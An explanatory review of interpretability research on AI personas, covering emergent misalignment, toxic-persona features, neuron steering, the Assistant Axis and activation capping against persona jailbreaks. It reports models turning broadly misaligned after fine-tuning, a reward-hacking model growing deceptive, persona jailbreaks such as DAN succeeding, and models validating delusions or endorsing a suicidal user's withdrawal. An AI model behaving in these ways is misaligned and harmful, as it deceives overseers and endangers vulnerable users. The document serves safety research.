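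Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

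Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, whereas an example answer contains a lot of information about its likely author, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The models' written reasoning also supports this. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the misaligned versions sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, or to AntiGPT and DAN, characters familiar from jailbreaks.

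Whether a model counts as misaligned depends on the test. The OpenAI team used 44 prompts and counted answers as misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Answers that only expressed a wish for more power did not count. Other groups use different questions and cut-offs, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

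Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's pre-training. They chose that text because they expected the representations behind the effect to form during pre-training. They then ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed, for every feature j:

increase in feature j = (mean aⱼ after fine-tuning) − (mean aⱼ before fine-tuning)

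They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. An increase is only a correlation, so they added each feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned the model became. They then tuned how strongly they added the most promising features, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. Adding any of the ten features that remained made the original model misaligned, and subtracting any of them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

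The most powerful feature was number 10 in the ranking, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat transcripts, on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. When the researchers added it to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. This evidence covers both text the model processed and text it generated, so it supports the label better than a list of passages alone would.

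The toxic persona feature also rose more in every misaligned fine-tune than in any aligned one, across all the fields of training data. When the team mixed good and bad training data, the model failed the misalignment test only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code, but the feature had already risen substantially at 5%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test but had become more deceptive.

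The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic quotations in fiction. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire made GPT-4o less accurate. Adding the toxic persona feature didn't, though it led the model to recommend more illegal acts. Each misaligned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes.

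The two-way steering results show that the feature can control the misbehaviour, and they are also some evidence that the model relies on it. Fine-tuning raised the feature without any steering, and steering it back down reduced the misbehaviour. But subtracting a fixed amount can do more than remove the feature. If its activation at some token is 3, subtracting 3f removes it, while subtracting 10f pushes it well below zero. Large subtractions could therefore suppress bad answers that reached the output by another route.

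The researchers also knew which bad behaviour they were looking for, and it was common and easy to grade. The fine-tuning was brief. To see how much knowing the behaviour helped, they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data and no test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to catch an unknown change in a model's persona, although someone would still have to interpret those 100 features or test them on some behaviour to find the harmful ones.

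### Single features in open models

GPT-4o is closed, so outsiders cannot check these results directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the approach on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They changed the comparison because post-training suppresses many unpleasant features, and any further fine-tuning might partly restore them. They trained two versions of each model, one on subtly harmful answers and one on good answers in the same field, and compared the two. This largely cancels out changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of answer quality.

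Models trained on harmful medical, legal or security answers gave misaligned responses in 17% to 35% of samples, depending on the model and field. The rate was at most 0.42% for the versions trained on good answers. A response counted as misaligned if an LLM judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Most of the 200 features that rose furthest in each comparison had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, groups of features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in which the model leaves its assistant role rose in all four models. The groups that fell concerned refusal, responses to people in crisis, empathetic language and identifying as an assistant. Bad medical advice therefore strengthens features of a villainous persona and weakens features connected with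 the default one.

The researchers picked about 30 promising features per model by their labels and added each one to the well-behaved version:

| | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate from that feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
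| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

All of these steering rates come from settings where at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The Gemma 3 feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to unlock an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and adding it made the model introduce itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. The strongest features in the other models resemble that persona less. Given the same prompt, Gemma 2 declared world domination when steered with one feature and called for mass mobilisation when steered with another.

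The 62% is an outlier. Only a fifth of the hand-picked features caused misalignment at all, and in the three smaller models the average best rate for a picked feature was between 2% and 5%. That was still far above the 0.06% to 0.20% for features drawn at random from the same list of 200, so choosing features by their labels did help. How far a feature had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered, so the correlation is useful for listing candidates but not for choosing among them. A feature's connections to later parts of the model may be more informative. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that these connections predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

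Vetter and colleagues then tried to repair the misaligned models. Subtracting the world-domination feature from Gemma 2 brought its misalignment rate close to 1% in all three fields. Adding back features that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well. In models trained on bad medical answers, a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut Llama's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, a feature for warnings about safety and consent cut Qwen's from 20.7% to 2.5%, and a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. Models trained on bad security answers were harder to repair, and incoherent answers remained as common as before.

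The repairs show that these features can help control a model, but they make it harder to judge whether the model normally relies on them. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair those models. A feature can evidently make a healthy model behave badly without being the reason a fine-tuned model does. Polite hedging may repair Gemma 2 because villains in the training text rarely hedge politely, so pushing the model toward that style makes a villainous answer less likely. This seems more plausible than the model's good character depending on polite hedging. The Llama result is more interesting for the default persona because the feature is explicitly about being an assistant. To show that Llama normally relies on it, researchers would need to remove the feature from a healthy model and see whether the Assistant disappears.

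### Tracing the features to web text

If these features represent characters from pre-training, the text that activates them should contain such characters. The four models' developers do not publish their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from an open corpus as a stand-in, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

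The top documents for many features described villains, manipulators and people who dominate others, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Other documents were first-person accounts of abuse or reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. The top documents for the sarcasm features covered many topics and shared only a mocking or cynical tone, so a developer who filtered the pre-training data for harmful subjects would miss much of this material.

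When the researchers next fine-tuned the models on a feature's top 1,000 documents, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, they also turned the documents into conversations, adding a prompt to match each text and keeping the human wording. The models did not become clearly misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers to 32% of questions. OpenAI's team had also found that training on human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly incoherent or slightly misaligned.

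GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, and these did work, with misalignment in Gemma 3 reaching 10.4% at less than 10% incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents produced only 4.0% under the same settings. The villainous content therefore matters, but so does something about how a language model writes it up. That might be the format or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment does not separate the two.

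Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. This fits the persona selection model well. The model already knew from stories that villains exist, and a villainous reply in the Assistant's own turn gives it evidence that the Assistant is one. However, the document search cannot show that the features came from text about villains, since it only finds text that activates them now. Testing their origin would mean adding or removing such documents and pre-training again, which is far more expensive.

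### From features to neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, and it may divide activations in ways the model does not use. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) points out that these networks learn their directions from scratch, without an explicit tie to the model's computations, and often do badly in tests of cause and effect. Neurons avoid this problem because the model computes with them.

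The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Here wⱼ is the fixed output vector of neuron j, and sⱼ is its activation, which depends on h. If wⱼ is (0.6, 0.8), the neuron adds (1.2, 1.6) to the residual stream when its activation is 2, and (−0.6, −0.8) when its activation is −1. Unlike ordinary activation steering, which adds a vector regardless of the context, a neuron adds its vector only when the text activates it.

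Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous of these neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition explained why, and sparse autoencoders were the proposed remedy. Several researchers now think the field gave up too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that ordinary design flaws made neurons in early image models look more tangled than necessary.

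Goodfire's measurements on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B give the idea firmer support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that most of the model's neurons have a single role, or one role that matters far more than the rest, though some are true mixtures of roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a judge given only that description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

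Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) by examining what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

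### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online atlas, tests whether single neurons can change who a model says it is. It records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its MLP neurons is pushed up and then down, on its own. The model has 36 layers with 12,288 of these neurons each, or 442,368 in total. Normally, it replies that it is Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, it said it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

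A push adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream:

h → h ± α × r × (w / length of w)

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α starts at 1.25, so the added vector is 25% longer than the typical activation it is added to. If the reply is incoherent, the program tries again with α at 1.0, then 0.75, and finally 0.5, which still adds a vector half as long as the typical activation. The program needed more than a million of these retries, which gives some idea of how disruptive the added vectors are.

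Pushes this large make it hard to conclude that Qwen has a smallpox neuron. The formula uses only the neuron's output vector, not its activation, and rescales that vector to a length it may never reach in normal use. A random vector of the same length might also produce strange identities, and the library's method doesn't include a comparison with random vectors. So the replies show that a very large intervention can control one answer. They are not evidence that the neurons are active when the model plays these characters, or that the Assistant relies on them.

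The library has other acknowledged limits. A neuron that changes the answer to "Who are you?" may do nothing on other prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. About a third of replies under strong pushes differ when only the batching changes. Clear personas are more stable, and 536 out of 580 reappeared in a rerun with three batch layouts.

Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, applied the same method to a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie normally answers as a person of its time, so the push moves it away from a human default. The identities it gave in reply include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen tested a selection of neurons, chosen partly to find interesting replies, so the results don't show how common such replies are. But they suggest that a strong push can produce odd identities even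 in a model whose default isn't an AI assistant.

### Neurons as steering vectors

Neurons might be able to replace the trait vectors and features that researchers currently have to train. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open-weight models without labelled examples. The selection drew on the passages that activate the neurons most, automated descriptions and a readout of what their output vectors contribute. Steering with the chosen output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples.

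A usable direction for adjusting a persona may therefore already exist in the model's weights and only need to be found. This also makes neurons a natural target for lasting edits to those weights. But a good match in steering is little evidence of what the neurons do without intervention, because the experimenter again chooses when and how strongly to steer.

Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning comes closer to showing how the model itself uses them. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pre-training. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The feature studies similarly found that bad training data strengthens representations the model already had.

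Switching off a single neuron can fail to reveal that a model relies on it. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, because several paths led to the same answer. If the default persona is spread out in the same way, the Assistant could survive the loss of any one neuron even though it normally uses all of them. A change in behaviour can also mislead. Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap examined, which aim to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, a model that has stopped acting like a villain may still have everything it needs to play one.

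## Holding the model near its default persona while it runs

The Assistant Axis is a less targeted tool than a single feature or neuron, but it relates directly to whether a model stays in its default persona. Lu and colleagues first used it to control models as they ran through ordinary activation steering, which pushes every activation along the axis by the same amount. They then developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection on the axis falls below a set minimum.

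### The steering formula

For the residual stream h at a chosen layer and a direction v, the steering formula is:

h ← h + αv

The arrow means that the sum replaces the old h. If v has length one, the projection of h onto v rises by α. With α = 3, a projection of 2 becomes 5 and a projection of 6 becomes 9. On the Assistant Axis, a positive α pushes the model towards the default Assistant and a negative α towards role-played characters.

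Researchers usually set α relative to the typical length of the residual stream, as they do with trait vectors. Lu and colleagues measured the average length at the target layer, using a public collection of real chats, and scaled the added vector to match. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* steered single features at 0.4 times the median length. If the median length at a layer is 100, that adds a vector of length 40 to every activation.

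The choice of layer and tokens matters too. The Assistant Axis experiments steered one middle layer (22 in Gemma 2 27B, 32 in Qwen 3 32B and 40 in Llama 3.3 70B). They steered every token, including those in the system prompt and the user's message. Maczan added the disclaimer vector only to tokens the model generated. Steering every token can change how a model reads a request as well as how it answers.

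### Steering away from the Assistant

Chat models often accept a role without giving up their identity. A model told to act as a lawyer may offer legal advice while explaining that it is a language model. To test whether the axis controls this, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. They wrote four system prompts for each role and combined them with five questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Are you role-playing?", making 1,000 prompts. An LLM judge then decided who seemed to be speaking. The main options were the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", and a mystical figure.

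Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on a new identity, but the kind of identity varied. Qwen mostly invented human lives. When it was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, the unsteered model named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, while the steered model said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman characters. Llama changed identity most readily and was evenly split between human and nonhuman characters, though it readily played a human even without steering. As a planner, it introduced itself as Ethan Thompson.

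Stronger steering produced a theatrical, mystical style, most clearly in Gemma and Llama. Gemma, in the role of a judge, said "I am the gavel". Llama, in the role of a planner, went from calling itself Ethan Thompson to calling itself Ka'zion, and described gazing into "the whispers of the cosmos". Anthropic, in its post about the work, suggests that this style may be what average role-playing looks like at the extreme. That is plausible, because the far end of the axis is the mean of every fully played role, and the roles included oracles, ghosts and leviathans. A very large push in any direction might also disrupt a model, but disruption alone would not explain why two models with separately computed axes arrived at the same style. The mystical replies were also at least readable, since the grader had a separate label for nonsense.

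All five questions are about the speaker's identity. The test therefore shows that the axis controls how strongly a model keeps identifying as the Assistant, but it gives little evidence about whether steering a model that is playing an economist would change its economic advice.

### Steering towards the Assistant

In a persona-based jailbreak, the user exploits the same willingness to play a role by asking the model to become a character who would comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a harmful persona and a related question from an existing dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When the models received the questions without a persona, they gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, so the persona accounts for nearly all of the harm. An LLM judge scored the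 answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model answered a harmless version of the question. For example, when asked about overhead costs in the role of a business owner who evades tax, Qwen normally recommended shell companies. With steering, it suggested negotiating better contracts with suppliers and outsourcing IT support.

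The published examples suggest that steering may weaken a harmful character more reliably than it restores the Assistant's judgement. When steered Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked about evading detection, it recommended strong passwords and regular software updates. It had apparently lost track of the character and the point of the question, rather than recognized the request as harmful. Steered Gemma, playing an activist who promotes self-harm as protest, still said that drastic measures are sometimes necessary, and only afterwards warned that self-harm is serious.

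A later study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found an effect of similar strength in Qwen. It combined one role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests when unsteered and 22.9% when steered strongly towards the Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate only to 57.7%. Lu and colleagues had also found that this made jailbreaks only slightly more successful, probably because a successful jailbreak has already moved the model off its default persona.

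Constant steering pushes every token, including the many already well within the Assistant's normal range. Anthropic warns that this could damage the model's abilities. A better method would steer only when the model is leaving its default persona, which requires detecting when that happens.

### Persona drift in conversation

Models can leave the default persona without any jailbreak. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind they wrote five user characters, such as a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism and turns to the model late at night. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each character, which gave 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The models under study had no system prompt.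 Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played all the users, so that the results would not depend on one simulator. With three models under study, that makes 3,600 conversations.

The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and projected them onto the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to their default in coding conversations and were mostly stable in writing conversations. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the projection ended up much lower. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Llama drifted most when the talk turned to AI subjectivity. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked it for particular literary voices. Long coding sessions may be less stable than these results suggest, since *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on such sessions and found substantial drift in some.

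Real users might cause less drift than the simulated ones, who had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model and not to be polite. Few people open a chat with that aim, though human reviewers did check that the transcripts seemed natural. The contrast between the four domains is stronger evidence than the size of the drift, because the simulated users had the same instructions in every domain.

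### What moves a model along the axis

The researchers next asked which messages cause drift. For each model, they converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict from each embedding where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

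These figures suggest that a model mostly responds to the latest message, and ends up far from the Assistant when the user keeps asking for things the Assistant would not normally write. If so, the model is not sliding a little further away each turn under its own momentum, as the word "drift" implies, and a change of subject should bring it back.

The regression covered all four domains together, so some of its success may come from distinguishing talk about code from talk about feelings. The latest message also depends on everything before it, including the model's own replies, so an exchange can still move the model away from its default persona over many turns, even if each reply depends mainly on the message just before it.

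Lu and colleagues also grouped similar messages and looked at the groups with the highest and lowest projections. Replies stayed close to the Assistant after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. They were furthest from it after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience is like, requested a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. For example, one user complained that the model was "still hedging", and another asked what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

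Some of these shifts are harmless, such as when a user asks for fiction in a rough, ironic voice far from the Assistant's usual prose. Shifts in emotional conversations are more worrying, because those users may be vulnerable and did not ask for a different character.

### Position on the axis and harmful answers

The projection would be a useful warning signal if it predicted bad behaviour. To test this, the researchers paired each of 275 roles with each of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 openings for each model. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, for about 1.2 million continuations. They compared the projection of the first reply with the share of harmful answers in the second turn.

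Models that began further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (r between 0.39 and 0.52), so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful answers. Much of the remainder depends on which character the model is playing. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but playing the demon leads to more harmful answers.

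The relationship is much more dependable near the Assistant end of the axis, where replies very rarely led to harmful answers. Replies far from that end could lead to either harmful or harmless ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. They propose using the projection to monitor, in real time, whether a deployed model is keeping to its intended identity. Judging by these results, such a monitor would raise many false alarms, since it cannot distinguish a harmless character, such as the angel, from a harmful one, such as the demon. Keeping a model near the Assistant has a similar drawback, because it gives up harmless characters along with harmful ones.

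### Activation capping

Activation capping puts a floor under the projection. At each layer where it operates, it changes the residual stream as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length one, h·v is the projection of h on it, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The function min returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, then h·v − τ is −3, so min returns −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, then h·v − τ is 1, so min returns 0 and h doesn't change. Constant steering with α = 3 would have added 3v in both cases.

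Capping changes an activation only along v, so it preserves whatever the activation encodes in directions at right angles to v. In the earlier example of a two-number residual stream, v was (0.6, 0.8) and h was (2, 1), with a projection of 2. Adding 3v, or (1.8, 2.4), gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. The part of h at right angles to v is (0.8, −0.6) both before and after. Later layers may still respond differently to the new total.

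"Capping" is a confusing name for a method that sets a minimum. Replacing min with max in the formula sets a maximum instead, which would suit a trait a developer wants to limit, such as sycophancy.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. This is unsurprising, because after one layer's correction, the next layer adds its own output to the residual stream, which can pull the projection back down.

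### Choosing the threshold and layers

To choose a threshold, the researchers reused the responses they had collected when mapping persona space. There were 912,000 for each model, including default answers and answers given in assigned roles or with assigned traits. The researchers projected these onto the axis and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability.

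Lu and colleagues counted the 25th percentile down from the Assistant end of the axis, whereas percentiles normally count up from the lowest value. Under the normal convention, a floor at the 25th percentile would affect only the quarter of responses least like the Assistant. The researchers report that the average default response lies at about the 25th percentile, which would be very odd if they had counted from the bottom, because the default persona sits near the top of the axis. Their appendix confirms the direction. In it they describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, and a stricter floor has to be a higher one. Their code documentation fits this reading too. There they describe capping as preventing activations from exceeding a threshold, which makes sense if the code measures distance away from the Assistant.

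The threshold is therefore fairly high. About three quarters of the collected responses fall below it, and a fair share of ordinary default answers must too, since the threshold is close to their average. Anthropic calls capping a "light-touch" method that can leave most behaviour untouched, but the cap probably acts fairly often in normal conversation, though it gives only a tiny push to an activation just below the threshold. It would act more often outside English, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that Qwen's average default state was above the threshold in English and below it in 30 other languages.

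The team also varied how many adjacent layers it capped and how deep in the model they were. In both models, the best layers came well after the middle layer used for constant steering:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer for constant steering | 22 | 32 of 64 | 40 of 80 |
| Numbers of adjacent layers tried for capping | none reported | 4, 8 and 16 | 8, 16 and 24 |
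| Best layers for capping | none reported | 46 to 53 | 56 to 71 |
| Best threshold | none reported | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

### How well capping worked

The researchers tested each setting on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks and four benchmarks: IFEval (541 instruction-following problems), MMLU Pro (1,400 general knowledge questions), GSM8k (1,000 mathematics problems) and EQ-Bench (171 emotional intelligence problems). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". For each setting, they added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks and compared the total with the reduction in harmful answers.

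The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its post. Neither document explains the difference, which might come from averaging the two models differently or from a separate set of runs. Both figures are relative to the rate without capping. If a model starts at the 65% to 89% reported for the unsteered models, a 60% reduction still leaves about 26% to 36% of the jailbreaks working. That is a large improvement, but still far above the few percent of harmful answers the models gave without an assigned persona.

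Some settings slightly improved scores on some benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that capping makes a model more capable. In a related experiment, running the models with different software lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so small differences in either direction may mean little.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the best setting using the same kind of prompts they used to measure its success. Picking the highest-scoring of many settings probably inflated the result only slightly, because with 1,100 prompts the standard error of a success rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points. But every prompt works by assigning the model a harmful persona, which the Assistant Axis should be good at resisting, so the result does not show how well capping would work against other kinds of jailbreaks.

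The models tested also limit the conclusion. The team switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and tested no mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Many of the most widely used models reason this way, use a mixture of experts, or both.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

The 60% figure concerns deliberate jailbreaks. For persona drift in longer conversations, the evidence that capping helps comes from a few case studies. In each, a person or a language model played a user whose behaviour might lead to worrying replies. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with the best capping setting.

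In one case, a jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The projection dropped, and Qwen provided unethical information. The projection fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough of these practical questions, the projection was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier requests, but it now refused one about obtaining a fake passport in half of the runs. This supports the idea that the latest messages matter most, since practical questions alone brought the model most of the way back to the Assistant persona.

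With capping, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The projection also no longer dropped at the start. The researchers measured the projection at the middle layer and capped only later layers. Since a layer's activations depend only on the text so far and the layers before it, the cap raised the projection indirectly, by changing the text the model wrote.

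The other cases developed more slowly. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned their family was concerned, Qwen was assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality, and it later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

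Another user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen presented itself as a constant companion, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible reference to suicide. In a similar conversation, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues say the original replies were clearly inappropriate, but they do not claim that the capped ones are the best way to handle such a crisis.

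These cases show that capping can prevent serious harm, but not how often it would. The researchers selected conversations that had gone badly, and a language model's output is partly random, so a second run without capping might sometimes have gone better too. The team also used the case studies to confirm its choice of settings, so they are not a fully independent test of those settings.

Replaying fixed messages also means that the user's later messages respond to things the uncapped model said and the capped model did not. The researchers found that this did not badly disrupt the conversations, but a real user might have calmed down after a more careful reply, or argued harder against it. A stronger test would let simulated users respond freely to capped and uncapped models across hundreds of conversations, as in the drift experiment, and compare how often each model does harm.

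### When the Assistant itself has changed

Capping makes sense only if the default persona is worth returning to. If fine-tuning has made the Assistant malicious, keeping the model near the Assistant end of the axis may achieve little. The Manifund funding proposal *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models* gives some preliminary evidence for this. The applicants tested the published Qwen caps on versions of the model deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned, and on the original model after writing a misaligned opening for its reply. Even the most aggressive caps did not reliably remove the misalignment.

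The applicants are not confident that capping fails in such cases, because the axis and thresholds came from the original Qwen and may not fit the fine-tuned versions, and because a reply with a prewritten misaligned opening is an unrealistic test. They propose recalculating the axis and thresholds for models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, then checking whether the new caps still work when the trigger is present.

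A threshold on a narrower direction may work better for altered models. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a LessWrong post, describes two methods that use a direction for honesty and change only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. They restored honesty about as well as constant steering did and largely avoided the loss of ability. The direction came from a well-behaved model and still worked after further fine-tuning. Steering along it raised the rate of honest answers from 46.2% to 79.4% in models with emergent misalignment, and from 53.6% to 81.2% when the dishonesty came from instructions.

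These figures are not directly comparable with the tests of the Qwen caps, which covered misalignment in general and were published without success rates. But honesty may be an easier target, because a direction for honesty separates good answers from bad ones whichever character gives them, while the angel and demon personas have the same position on the Assistant Axis.

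## Writing the change into the weights

Steering and capping depend on extra code that isn't included when the model is copied. The code can also be incompatible with software for running models quickly, which is usually built to run the same fixed sequence of calculations every time. Editing the weights avoids both problems. Some kinds of steering can be reproduced exactly in the weights, but others need a part that the model doesn't have.

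### Which interventions fit into existing weights

Many layers in a neural network compute Wa + b, where a is a list of activations, W is a matrix of weights, and b, the bias, is a stored vector that the layer adds whatever its input. Constant steering also adds a fixed vector, αv, so replacing b with b + αv has exactly the same effect. This works only if the steering applies to every token. Maczan's disclaimer vector was applied only to the model's replies, so it couldn't be written into a bias, which would also affect the user's messages.

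Many recent models have no biases, but some of their activations hardly change from one token to the next, and these can have the same effect as a bias. Suppose the third entry of a is always close to 10. The layer then adds about ten times the third column of W to its output, so adding 0.1αv to that column adds about αv to the output at every token. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that training can produce this kind of edit on its own. To stop Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model without biases, from repeating itself endlessly when it reasons about mathematics, Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change makes the most difference. Most of the change fell on the most nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those channels.

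Ordinary fine-tuning can also amount to an added bias. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves W unchanged and trains a small correction to add to it. In many cases, the correction did little more than add a constant steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. So changing the weights isn't necessarily subtler than adding a steering vector at run time.

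Removing a direction also has an exact equivalent. If a layer's output is o = Wa and v has length one, removing v from the output gives

o − (v · o)v = (I − vvᵀ)Wa

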